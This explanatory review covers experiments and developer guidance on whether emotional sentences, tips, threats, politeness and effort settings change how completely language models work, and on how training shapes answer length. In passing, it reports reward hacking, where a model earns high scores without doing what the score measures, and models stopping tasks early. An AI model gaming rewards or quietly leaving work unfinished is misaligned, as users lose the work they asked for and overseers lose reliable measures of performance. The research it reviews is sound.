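In April 2026, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues at Harvard, tested prompts that began with a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" GPT-4o wrote the sentences, under instructions not to alter the question. The researchers ran three open models at temperature 0 on six benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic to medical exams and everyday social situations.

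Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and no emotion helped consistently. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where an emotion that helped one model could hurt another.

On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, the researchers also reported results for a fourth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It got 94.97% of the problems right with the plain prompt and between 94.62% and 95.42% with the six emotions. The difference between the highest and lowest emotion scores is only about ten questions in the standard test of 1,319.

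The happy sentence raised the accuracy of all four models, though by no more than 0.23 points, and the angry one lowered it in all four, by up to 1.80. By chance alone, at least two of the six emotions would shift all four models in the same direction about one time in six. When the happy sentence was moved to the end of the prompt, three of the four models scored lower than they did with the plain prompt.

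Paraphrasing the question lowered scores far more than adding emotion did. Zhao and colleagues tested a paraphrase for each emotion, and the one for surprise was the worst for all four models, lowering their scores by between 6.6 points (DeepSeek) and 7.8 points (Llama 3.3). They conclude that rewording the question matters more than adding a feeling to it. But the paraphrases may also have damaged some problems, for instance by dropping a number. Such similar losses across different models would fit that explanation. If so, the losses don't show prompt sensitivity, because the models were no longer answering the same question.

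Stronger wording made little difference. On the medical questions, accuracy fell slightly as "I am afraid" became "very afraid" and then "extremely afraid", and the changes were similar for the other emotions. On 219 of these questions, sentences written by four graduate students gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o.

The sentences differ from the users' remedies because calling a question disgusting doesn't imply that the answer needs more effort, as saying that a career depends on it might. The benchmarks also measure accuracy on questions with short answers, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that effects may be larger in open-ended writing or longer conversations.

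### Choosing an emotion for each question

A near-zero average can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Zhao and colleagues tried to take advantage of this variation with EmotionRL, a small program that chooses one of the six emotions for each question before the question goes to the model.

To train the program, they ran the model on every training question with all six emotions and recorded a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. They then converted the six results into target weights. If *r* is the result for one emotion, its weight is

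*e*ʳ ÷ (the sum of *e*ʳ over all six emotions).

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with happiness and fear but not with the other four emotions. Happiness and fear each get a weight of 0.29, and the others get 0.11 each. The program learns to predict these weights from a numerical summary of the question's meaning. For a new question, it picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, adds the matching sentence and queries the model once.

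If the model answers a question correctly with all six emotions, or incorrectly with all six, every weight is one sixth and the program learns nothing from that question about which emotion to choose. Most GSM8K questions must be of this kind, because accuracy there is about 95% whatever the emotion.

Zhao and colleagues report that EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks in this test. They describe the gains as modest and show them only in a chart. But the average is easy to beat. Using the emotion that did best in training for every question would often beat it too, so the result doesn't establish that different questions need different emotions.

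It also doesn't establish that the emotions matter. If the researchers had instead trained the program on six neutral sentences about the weather, each sentence would probably still have made some answers right and others wrong, because models are sensitive to small changes in wording. The program might have learned to predict part of that pattern.

EmotionRL would be hard to use against laziness because its training requires many questions with known answers. Someone whose chatbot stopped a table after three lines has only one request and no known answer to score the response against.

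### Discouraging the model

Some of the researchers behind EmotionPrompt also tested discouraging sentences. In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added ten of them, such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set," to the same 45 tasks and tested five of the six models from the earlier paper. They reported improvements of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench. As in the earlier paper, these figures match the scores of the best sentences. The average sentence improved the results by about 3% and 19%, and most of the 19% gain comes from machine-written prompts with very low starting scores.

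With human-written prompts and no solved examples, the average discouraging sentence lowered accuracy on Instruction Induction from 56.08% to 54.37%. With five solved examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 59.47% to 64.15%. The second result is the strongest in the paper because all five models improved with both human-written and machine-written prompts, and the gain didn't depend on selecting the best sentence. If the sentences had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten would improve about once in a thousand times.

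The comparisons may not be independent, though. Wang and colleagues chose the solved examples at random and don't say whether the plain prompt had the same examples as the others. If the plain prompt got less useful examples by chance, every discouraging sentence could have looked helpful.

Even if the gain is real, discouragement may not be the cause. In the same setting, GPT-4 gained 2.3 points from the average discouraging sentence, close to the 2.0 it had gained from the average encouraging one. If telling the model that it lacks ability helps about as much as telling it to believe in its abilities, the sentences probably work through something other than their message.

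The researchers also used TruthfulQA to test whether discouragement made answers more truthful and informative. ChatGPT and Vicuna gave slightly more true answers on average, but the share of informative answers fell from 34% to 31% for ChatGPT and from 31% to 21% for Vicuna. Most of these effects were smaller than the differences between this experiment and the EmotionPrompt test. With the plain prompt, for example, 77% of Vicuna's answers were true in the EmotionPrompt test and 39% in this one.

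### Threats and longer answers

Samancioglu (2025), in *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the original complaint by measuring the length and style of open-ended answers. Samancioglu collected 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, including policy analysis, programming and translation. The prompts included a control and five versions that added pressure, for example by warning that "people will be significantly harmed if this analysis is inadequate".

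The most striking results came from Claude's policy analyses when the prompt called it a senior expert whose reputation depended on the work. The answers were 173% longer than with the control prompt, a highly significant difference, and formal language increased by 1,336%.

This is better evidence for longer answers than most users had, but the prompt combined a threat with a direct request for fuller work. Every version, including the control, asked for a comprehensive response, and the expert version also asked for "the thoroughness expected of your expertise level". The other four versions added pressure without this extra request, so they are a fairer test of threats. One of them, the warning about harm, was followed by a 973% increase in length when Gemini wrote code, though the p-value of .042 is less convincing.

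In one published example, length is a particularly poor guide to quality. Asked for a Python function that sorts a list of integers, the model wrote two lines that call Python's built-in sorting function. When the prompt called the model a senior engineer and said that failure could have serious consequences, it wrote 1,247 characters. The longer program checks its input, calls the same built-in function and checks that the list is sorted. Some of this might be useful in a critical system, but the short answer was already complete. Samancioglu reports a 1,302% increase, counting the short function as 89 characters, although the version printed in the paper has fewer than 50.

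None of the measures checks whether an answer is correct. The longer answer about a policy proposal includes a $2.3 billion infrastructure estimate, but the paper doesn't print the proposal, so readers can't tell whether the number came from it or the model made it up.

The overall count of improvements is also hard to interpret. Samancioglu reports significant positive effects in 176 responses, or 5.2%, but a significance test compares groups of responses, not individual ones. Elsewhere, Samancioglu describes the same 5.2% as a share of conditions. Negative effects, such as less certain language, appeared in about a third of conditions. Threats may well make some answers longer, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that they make answers better.

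### Polite and rude wording

Rudeness briefly had a reputation for improving answers. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite wording to 84.8% with very rude wording, a difference equal to two questions out of 50.

The gap disappeared in a larger test by the same researchers. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects. They added openings in seven tones, from flattery to threats, and ran each version ten times on four models. GPT-4o scored 88.47% with the very polite opening and 88.16% with the very rude one. Across all seven tones, accuracy varied by 0.8 to 3.0 points, depending on the model, and no tone was best for all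 four.

Other researchers have found a slight advantage for good manners. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Neutral or very polite prompts led to higher accuracy than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and lower accuracy in five. The differences were mostly small, and the comparisons overlap because both kinds of prompt were compared with the same very rude ones.

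*No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) measured the quality of whole answers, using 22,500 responses to 1,500 prompts in three languages. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, but the effect varied between languages and models. The score rewards both depth and conciseness, so a higher score could mean a fuller answer or a shorter one.

Kumar and Dobariya also measured answer length, which tone seemed to affect much more. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer and what else each opening asked for.

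| Tone | What the opening also asked for | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Insight | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | Help | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | Careful evaluation | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | A single letter | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | No extra text, an immediate answer | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
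| Very rude | No useless commentary, an answer right now | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | An instant answer | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the shortest average was 44% below the longest. But the second column suggests a simpler explanation than tone. The flattering, very polite and polite openings didn't ask for speed or brevity, and they produced the three longest averages for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. The neutral opening asked for a single letter, although the system prompt told the models to show their reasoning. Kumar and Dobariya kept the openings to a similar length so that only the tone would differ, but the instructions differed too. A fairer test would make the same request for a short answer once politely and once rudely.

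The longer answers were not reliably better, either. Flash Lite was most accurate with the neutral opening, which also led to its shortest answers.

*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by contrast, estimates that polite prompts lead to answers about 14 tokens shorter. It compared prompts classified as polite with other prompts, so the difference may partly reflect what people were asking for. It is also only about ten words, too few to account for a missing function or the rest of an unfinished table.

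## What developers wrote into their own prompts and guides

Some AI product developers tried the same kinds of appeal as their users. In February 2025, word spread online that Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, contained a strange system prompt. In *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, Willison (2025) describes confirming this by installing the app and searching the readable text in one of its program files for "cancer".

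The prompt cast the model as an expert coder who desperately needed money for their mother's cancer treatment. In this scenario, Codeium, the company behind Windsurf, had let the coder pretend to be an AI, and the coder's predecessor "was killed for not validating their work themselves". Codeium would pay the coder $1 billion for completing the task fully without extraneous changes.

This prompt mixes high stakes, a penalty and a reward with ordinary instructions to check the work, finish the task and leave everything else alone. As with the message about missing fingers, any improvement could have come from the ordinary instructions. The last instruction guards against the opposite of laziness, where a model changes more than the user wanted.

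Windsurf engineer Andy Zhang responded that the prompt was "purely for r&d" and that neither Cascade, the editor's coding assistant, nor any other production feature used it. This is consistent with Willison's search, which showed that Codeium shipped the text in the app but not that the app ever sent it to a model. Zhang didn't say whether the research found any benefit. Willison had assumed that recent models no longer needed such prompts, and he wondered whether Codeium had test results showing otherwise.

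Three months later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin made a much broader claim. Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much* reported that he said on a panel in Miami that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them" and that people in AI don't talk about this much. Brin may have seen internal results, but he didn't specify a task or what he meant by "better". Published tests of threats, such as those by Samancioglu and by Kumar and Dobariya, give little support to a claim about all models.

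### OpenAI on bribes and capital letters

In its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a model from April 2025, OpenAI told developers that capital letters and incentives "like bribes or tips" were generally unnecessary. It suggested starting without them and adding them only if needed. It also warned that GPT-4.1 might follow emphasised instructions in old prompts too strictly, presumably because OpenAI had trained it to take instructions more literally than its predecessors did.

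OpenAI did not claim that offering the model a tip has no effect, and it gave no test results on tipping. Its example of a rule that backfires is telling the model that it must call a tool, such as a search function, before it replies to the user. If the model lacks the information the tool needs, it may make up the inputs or leave them empty. OpenAI recommends adding an instruction to ask the user for whatever is missing.

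OpenAI, however, used forceful language in its own prompts. The company published the one behind its highest score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. In it, OpenAI offers no tip and makes no threat, but orders the model to "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem", demands a perfect solution and insists, in a sentence written entirely in capitals, that the model can solve the problem without the internet. OpenAI didn't compare the prompt with a lower-case version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the capitals helped.

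OpenAI recommended three reminders for agents: keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, look things up instead of guessing, and plan before each use of a tool. OpenAI said that together they raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%", which could mean percentage points or a relative gain. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1, the starting score was about 35% in the first case and about 46% in the second. Either gain is far larger than the half point that a promised bonus added in Belotti and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks and models were different.

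The first reminder addresses laziness directly, since OpenAI wrote it to stop the model from handing control back to the user too early. Like a promised tip, it is a sentence added to an unchanged task, but it states what the developer wants without offering money or claiming hardship.

OpenAI also admitted that, in isolated cases, GPT-4.1 still resisted writing very long, repetitive answers, such as an analysis of hundreds of items one by one. Wensing had a similar problem in 2023, when GPT-4 suggested a different tool for his list of dates. For such jobs, OpenAI advised developers to firmly tell the model to write everything out, and to consider splitting up the work or accepting a more concise approach.

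### From encouragement to restraint

Anthropic at first recommended encouraging the model. In the August 2025 version of its guide to the Claude 4 models, it suggested adding "Don't hold back. Give it your all." to requests for the visible part of a website or app. Tom's Guide's *Want to make the most out of Claude 4* passed this on to readers as "a quick cheat phrase".

Anthropic published no measurements of the phrase and followed it with much more specific suggestions, such as asking for animated transitions. In another example, it expanded "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request for as many relevant features as possible. An addition like this changes what the user is asking for, which a workaround doesn't. Anthropic reasoned that the Claude 4 models followed instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so customers who wanted more than they had literally requested might now have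 to say so. A sparse dashboard from such a model isn't necessarily a lazy answer, because it may be exactly what the prompt described.

The same literalness can lead a model to leave work to the user. Anthropic notes in *Prompting best practices*, which covers its models up to November 2026, that Claude sometimes responds to "can you suggest some changes" with suggestions alone, even if the user wanted the changes made. The solution is to write "Change this function" instead.

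Anthropic also advises developers to explain why they want something. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Users who claimed to have no fingers also gave the model a practical reason, though the claim was usually false.

Claude may start wrapping up a task as it approaches the limit on how much text it can process at once. Some programs automatically condense the earlier text so that the work can continue. Anthropic suggests that developers of such programs tell the model about the condensing and instruct it not to stop early.

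For some later models, Anthropic gives the opposite advice. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so wording that got earlier models to use a tool often enough can make these models use it too often. Anthropic recommends softening "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...". It also says both models tend to create extra files and add flexibility that nobody requested, and it supplies a prompt to limit them to necessary changes. However, a sample prompt for web design in the same guide still uses emphatic wording, ending with "it is critical that you think outside the box!"

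In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) tested for Anthropic how such leftovers affect a newer model. Martin made six versions of a clean prompt for handling customer-support requests, each with one outdated feature. One said "be maximally thorough" and another "verify twice". The others had a fixed six-step procedure, an instruction to reason in a scratchpad, contradictory rules about refunds, or a setting that Anthropic had withdrawn.

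Switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 cut the average cost by around 18%, because input costs less on the newer model. An automatic audit that removed the outdated features saved a further 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

Martin attributes the gain in accuracy to fixing the withdrawn setting, the contradictory rules and the scratchpad, so removing the two requests for extra care apparently made little difference to accuracy. Those requests did create extra work with Opus 5, where "verify twice" duplicated an order lookup on every refund and "be maximally thorough" led to dozens of unneeded searches. But Martin reports savings only as an average across the six prompts, so it is unclear how much removing the thoroughness line saved. The results from customer support may also not apply to open-ended research, where extra searches are more likely to find something useful.

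### Words that Claude Code looked for

For a while, asking a model to think harder was a documented command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In April 2025, Anthropic recommended four phrases, "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink", each supposed to give the model a larger budget for reasoning before it answered. Willison, in *Claude Code*, examined the program's code to see whether this was a feature of the model or of the program, and found the following rules.

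| Words in the user's message | Number of tokens |
|---|---|
| "ultrathink", "think harder" or "think really hard", among others | 31,999 |
| "megathink", "think hard" or "think deeply", among others | 10,000 |
| "think" | 4,000 |

The program converted the message to lower case and checked for these expressions from the top of the table down. The order mattered because "think harder" contains "think", so checking for the shorter word first would have allotted only 4,000 tokens. Anthropic had described four increasing levels, but the code had three, with "think harder" and "ultrathink" both at 31,999.

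These rules matched text regardless of its meaning. In the code Willison published, "I don't think this works" and "rethink the layout" would both have matched the last rule. An ordinary program spotted the word and set a budget, whereas a plea can work only through the model's reaction to it. Typing "ultrathink" into another company's chatbot would not have set a budget, although the word might still have influenced the answer.

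By January 2026, typing "ultrathink" in Claude Code no longer increased the thinking budget, because the default had risen to the maximum of 31,999 tokens. A Japanese user's post, *七色に光る「ultrathink」を取り戻せ!* (roughly, "Bring back the rainbow-coloured ultrathink!"), reproduced the tool's new message: "Ultrathink no longer does anything. Thinking budget is now max by default." The budget was only an upper limit, and the model still used less of it on easy questions.

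### Effort as a trained setting

Anthropic had meanwhile introduced effort levels. LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter* documents a trial version dated 24 November 2025, which worked only with Opus 4.5. OpenAI had a similar control, which for GPT-5.1 offered the reasoning levels none (the default), low, medium and high. The next table summarises the five levels in Anthropic's *Effort*, as of November 2026.

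| Level | What it does | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Saves many tokens, with some loss of capability | Simple tasks that need speed |
| Medium | Saves a moderate number of tokens | Agent tasks that balance speed, cost and quality |
| High | Spends as many tokens as the task needs | Complex reasoning and difficult code |
| Xhigh | Extends capability for long work | Agent and coding tasks of more than 30 minutes |
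| Max | Puts no constraint on spending | The deepest reasoning and most thorough analysis |

Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the choice of model determines which set of fixed numbers, learned in training, processes the request, while the effort level influences how much that model does. The software sends the effort level with the prompt, and Anthropic has trained the model to behave differently at each level. At a higher level, Claude reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before returning to the user. At a lower level, it is more likely to ask for information than to use tokens finding it.

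Martin adds that Anthropic's system writes the setting into the prompt, ahead of the developer's own text. An effort level therefore reaches the model much as a promised tip does, as extra input that can change what the model writes. But Anthropic defined the effort levels and trained the model on what to do at each, while the effect of a tip depends on whatever the model happens to have learned about payment.

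Anthropic found that telling its Fable 5.2 model to answer directly, without deliberating, didn't stop the model from reasoning first at medium effort or above, and it advises lowering the effort level instead. The company's general advice does include a prompt for reducing how often other models reason. It also reports that "think thoroughly" often works better than a detailed plan written by a person.

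In Martin's figures, Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max effort, for $19.00, on the 50 hardest tasks of a coding benchmark called FrontierCode. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. As effort increased, the later Fable 5.1 rose from about 53% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at more than seven times the cost. The last step up to max added only half a point, which Martin considers indistinguishable from noise.

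Raising the effort level doesn't guarantee a complete answer. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", but developers also set a hard limit on total output, including reasoning. Long reasoning can use up this limit and cut the response off, even in the middle of a list. Anthropic therefore recommends a generous limit at the higher levels.

More effort doesn't necessarily mean a longer answer, either. Although the effort setting can affect all the tokens a model produces, Anthropic reports that it barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's. For both models, the company advises developers to ask for the length they want in the prompt. OpenAI offers a separate verbosity setting for GPT-5.5. It also suggests telling coding agents which tests to run, what counts as finished and when to continue without asking.

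### A complaint about a default

In 2026, some Claude Code users complained about the default effort level for Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Code's 'Ultrathink' Is Back, and It's the Single Best Power-User Trick*, an article on a productivity website, Anthropic had set it to medium. The article claims that code quality dropped, users noticed immediately, and their protests led Anthropic to restore the "ultrathink" keyword in version 2.1.68.

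This is weak evidence that the model's work got worse, because people who know a default was lowered may notice mistakes they would previously have ignored. But unlike ChatGPT users in 2023, they had a specific change to blame and could reverse it by choosing a higher level.

The default moved in the opposite direction with Opus 4.7. Anthropic added the xhigh level, and allthings.how reported that Claude Code made it the default for paying customers on the day of the model's release. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommended keeping that default. The old keyword, "ultrathink", also remained in use. A claudefa.st guide that covers a change of 28 September 2026 still explained how it combines with ultracode, a separate Claude Code setting that lets the program divide a large task among many agents.

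### Advice for the models of late 2026

When Claude gets something wrong, Hallie recommends first checking whether the prompt is vague or missing information. If the prompt is clear, the type of failure indicates which setting to change. A model that skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned a refactoring partway through needs a higher effort level. If the model had the information and clearly worked at the task but still got the answer wrong, a more capable model is needed. The placeholders GPT-4 Turbo left in Gauthier's refactoring tasks would count as a failure of effort.

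Anthropic's recommended effort level depends on the model. For Fable 5.2, which it sells for demanding reasoning and long agent tasks, the company suggests starting at high, because that level already provides most of the gain. It also suggests starting at high for Sonnet 5.5, but medium is enough for well-specified coding tasks, and medium or low for chat. Haiku 5.5, intended for large numbers of quick requests, starts at medium. Anthropic warns that at low effort and with long agent prompts, Haiku is more likely to skip a search, stop early or omit a check. Users called similar failures lazy in 2023, and Anthropic now documents them as a tradeoff of using a cheaper setting.

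Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas Opus 5 defaulted to high, so a developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level gets a lower one. This doesn't necessarily make the results worse, because the same level can mean different amounts of work in different models. On the coding benchmark CursorBench, for instance, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Anthropic advises developers to retest several levels each time they change models.

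The Claude app also has effort levels, which Anthropic describes as controlling how thorough each response is. In a course for users, Anthropic suggests running a regular task at the default level, noting how complete the answer is and how much revision it needs, then repeating the task one level lower. As with a tip, the comparison requires several answers at each level.

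## What the cases suggest about how training sets a model's effort

Anthropic trains its models to do more or less work depending on the effort level. Models are presumably not trained to adjust their effort in response to a promised tip or a false date. If these prompts do change how much work a model does, the change must be a by-product of other training, either on human writing in pretraining or with ratings and rewards in post-training.

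The table compares the main tests. Most changes are relative to the plain prompt.

| Remedy | Tested by | Models | Outcome measured | Effect | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 tip | Vogel | ChatGPT | Length | 11% longer | Superhuman also got longer answers |
| Tips of $1 to $1,000 | Salinas and Morstatter | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | Accuracy | −8.1 to +10.8 points | Four models, with conflicting results |
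| $0.50 bonus | Belotti and colleagues | 23 models from 2025–26 | Accuracy | +0.1 points | 20 attempts per model and task |
| May instead of December | Lynch | GPT-4 Turbo | Length | December 4.9% shorter | A rerun found no significant difference |
| No hands, blindness, a tip and fear of truncated code | Gauthier | GPT-4 Turbo | Refactoring tasks passed | Lower score | Fell in both edit formats |
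| Average emotional sentence | Li and colleagues | Six models | Accuracy on easy tasks | +0.1 to +2.1 points | Vaugrante and colleagues found about 1%, not significant |
| Emotional sentence | Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | Human ratings | 10.9% higher | 30 questions, one answer per prompt |
| Emotional opening | Zhao and colleagues | Four models | Accuracy in arithmetic | −1.8 to +0.5 points | Six emotions, no consistent benefit |
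| Expert role, reputation at stake | Samancioglu | Claude | Length | 173% longer | The largest of many comparisons |
| Very rude instead of very polite wording | Dobariya and Kumar | GPT-4o | Accuracy | +4 points | −0.3 points in their larger test |
| Passage demanding good work | *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Seven models | Paired comparisons | Won 76.8% | Better in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task |

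### What the tests could detect

Users complained that answers left out work, but most of the academic tests scored whether a short answer was correct. Suppose that mentioning a career raises the share of eight-item lists a model finishes from 60% to 80%. People who often ask for such lists would notice, but a multiple-choice score would stay the same, because the model only has to name one option and does so with or without the plea. Vaugrante and colleagues collected enough answers to detect a change of about two points in accuracy, but they could still have missed this improvement. Their null result is evidence against the claim that emotional sentences make models reason better, but it doesn't refute users' reports of unfinished work.

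Even among tests of correctness, the type of question affects the result. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to write answers that another model scored highly, and in some runs they deducted points for every token. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right when it had to answer them in its own words. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU didn't change, so testing only on MMLU would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

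Accuracy can still be some evidence of effort, since working through a hard problem takes more work than guessing. But extra work doesn't always raise the score, as with GPT-4o's longer step-by-step answers.

The users may still be wrong that such appeals work. Gauthier's refactoring test and Nahum and colleagues' graded assignments came closest to measuring completeness, and neither showed a reliable benefit.

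### Five explanations

Several of the following explanations could be true at once, and some cases fit more than one of them.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model imitates people who work harder when more is at stake | Larger rewards lead to more work and a refused tip to less, while a neutral sentence has no effect |
| Preference optimization taught the model a default length, which cues can shift | Answers get longer or shorter without necessarily becoming more complete, mainly in models trained on ratings |
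| The added sentence tells the model how complete an answer the user wants | A plain request for a full answer works as well as the appeal |
| The sentence suggests a different reader or kind of text | Style and content change to suit that reader, and length can go either way |
| The effect is prompt sensitivity and chance | Meaningless changes to the prompt do as much, and effects shrink or reverse in larger tests |

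### Imitating people with more at stake

A model that had learned from people how payment affects work should do more for $1,000 than for $1, and less when the user refuses to pay. Vogel's four averages followed that order. In Salinas and Morstatter's larger test, however, all three Llama 2 models did worse with the largest tip than with the smallest. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that models imitate people's working year, since their nine models showed no common winter slump in accuracy.

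The best evidence that models imitate human effort comes from Nahum and colleagues, who got shorter and worse answers when they told models that a task was meaningless. People also put less effort into pointless work. But the same remark could be a hint that a brief answer will do, which would explain the result without imitation.

Imitation would be more plausible if researchers could find something inside a model that responds to a user's distress and changes what the model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. They averaged the activity for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred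 in neutral text. This gave them a list of numbers, called a vector, for each emotion, which they could use to measure how strongly that vector was present when the model processed other text.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote about 18 months without work and an eviction notice, the vector for "desperate" was active just before the model began its reply, although the message didn't contain that word. In another test, the researchers changed only the painkiller dose a user claimed to have taken, and the activity changed with the danger. A plea about a career may well have a similar effect.

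To find out whether the vectors influence behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between activities, using every ordered pair from a list of 64, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 choices. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. They then added an emotion vector to the model's internal activity at the words describing some of the activities and repeated the test. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, the first change would make it choose the altered one about

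1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 77%

of the time, and the second would reduce that to about 15%. Across the 35 emotions tested in this way, the effect on the ratings closely followed the correlation between each emotion and the model's original preferences.

This is evidence that something like an emotion can change a model's choices, though the researchers stress that it doesn't imply the model feels anything. They also report effects on flattery and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But a model that chooses an activity doesn't necessarily do it well, as Nahum and colleagues found with promised rewards.

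### A default length learned from ratings

Preference optimization often uses a reward model, a second model that learns from raters' choices to give answers a score. If two answers have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first is

*e*^*R*₁ ÷ (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

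If a reward model scores longer answers higher, the assistant can raise its score just by writing more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the benefit of training with a reward model comes from length, using small Llama models and three preference datasets.

| Source of the preferences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length reward |
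|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rating answers to open questions | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on technical answers | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatically produced pairs of chat replies | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

For the fourth column, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much scores rose within each group. For the last column, they dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. The resulting models beat their starting versions about as often as the normally trained ones did. OpenAI models judged these comparisons in place of human raters, and they may favour long answers themselves. But length alone doesn't explain the wins, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave worse results on two of the three collections, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length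 training.

The preferences leaned only slightly towards longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched between 55.7% and 63.1% of them. But the correlation between an answer's length and the score the reward model gave it was between 0.55 and 0.72. A mild preference among raters can thus become a strong one in the reward model, and training then pushes the assistant towards longer answers.

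This bias would make an assistant wordy, which is the opposite of what users complained about in 2023. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models can also be biased against long answers. For a set of arithmetic problems, the researchers gave five reward models a wrong solution of about 184 words on average and a correct one in two versions, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. A model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often in either version. An older reward model did so more often when the correct solution was padded. Several newer ones did so less often, although their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length. The researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

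A similar overcorrection could have made ChatGPT lazy, which would fit Ma and Liu's hypothesis that raters taught models to be brief. But the evidence is indirect, because the newer reward models in this test appeared after the 2023 complaints, and the padded solutions contained no more of the requested work than the short ones. A reward model that penalises padding encourages laziness only if it also penalises length that the task requires.

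If training did set a default length, an added sentence could still shift it. Lamparth and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of this kind of training: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

*e*^(*R*/β),

where *R* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose that a model finishes a long table in 40% of runs before this training and stops early in 60%, and that the reward model scores the unfinished table higher by exactly β. Training then multiplies the odds of stopping early by *e*, or about 2.7, and the model finishes in only 20% of runs.

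Now suppose the starting model would have finished in 60% of runs when the prompt included a sentence about a career. If the reward model's preference doesn't change, the trained model finishes in 36% of runs with this sentence and 20% without it. A habit learned from human writing can therefore survive training that makes the model lazier overall, so the first two explanations are compatible.

### Rewards for thorough answers

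Developers can also reward completeness more directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. A grading model checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. If a rubric listed eight challenges with equal weight, an answer covering five would earn 0.625 and one covering all eight would earn 1.

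In the medical and science rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

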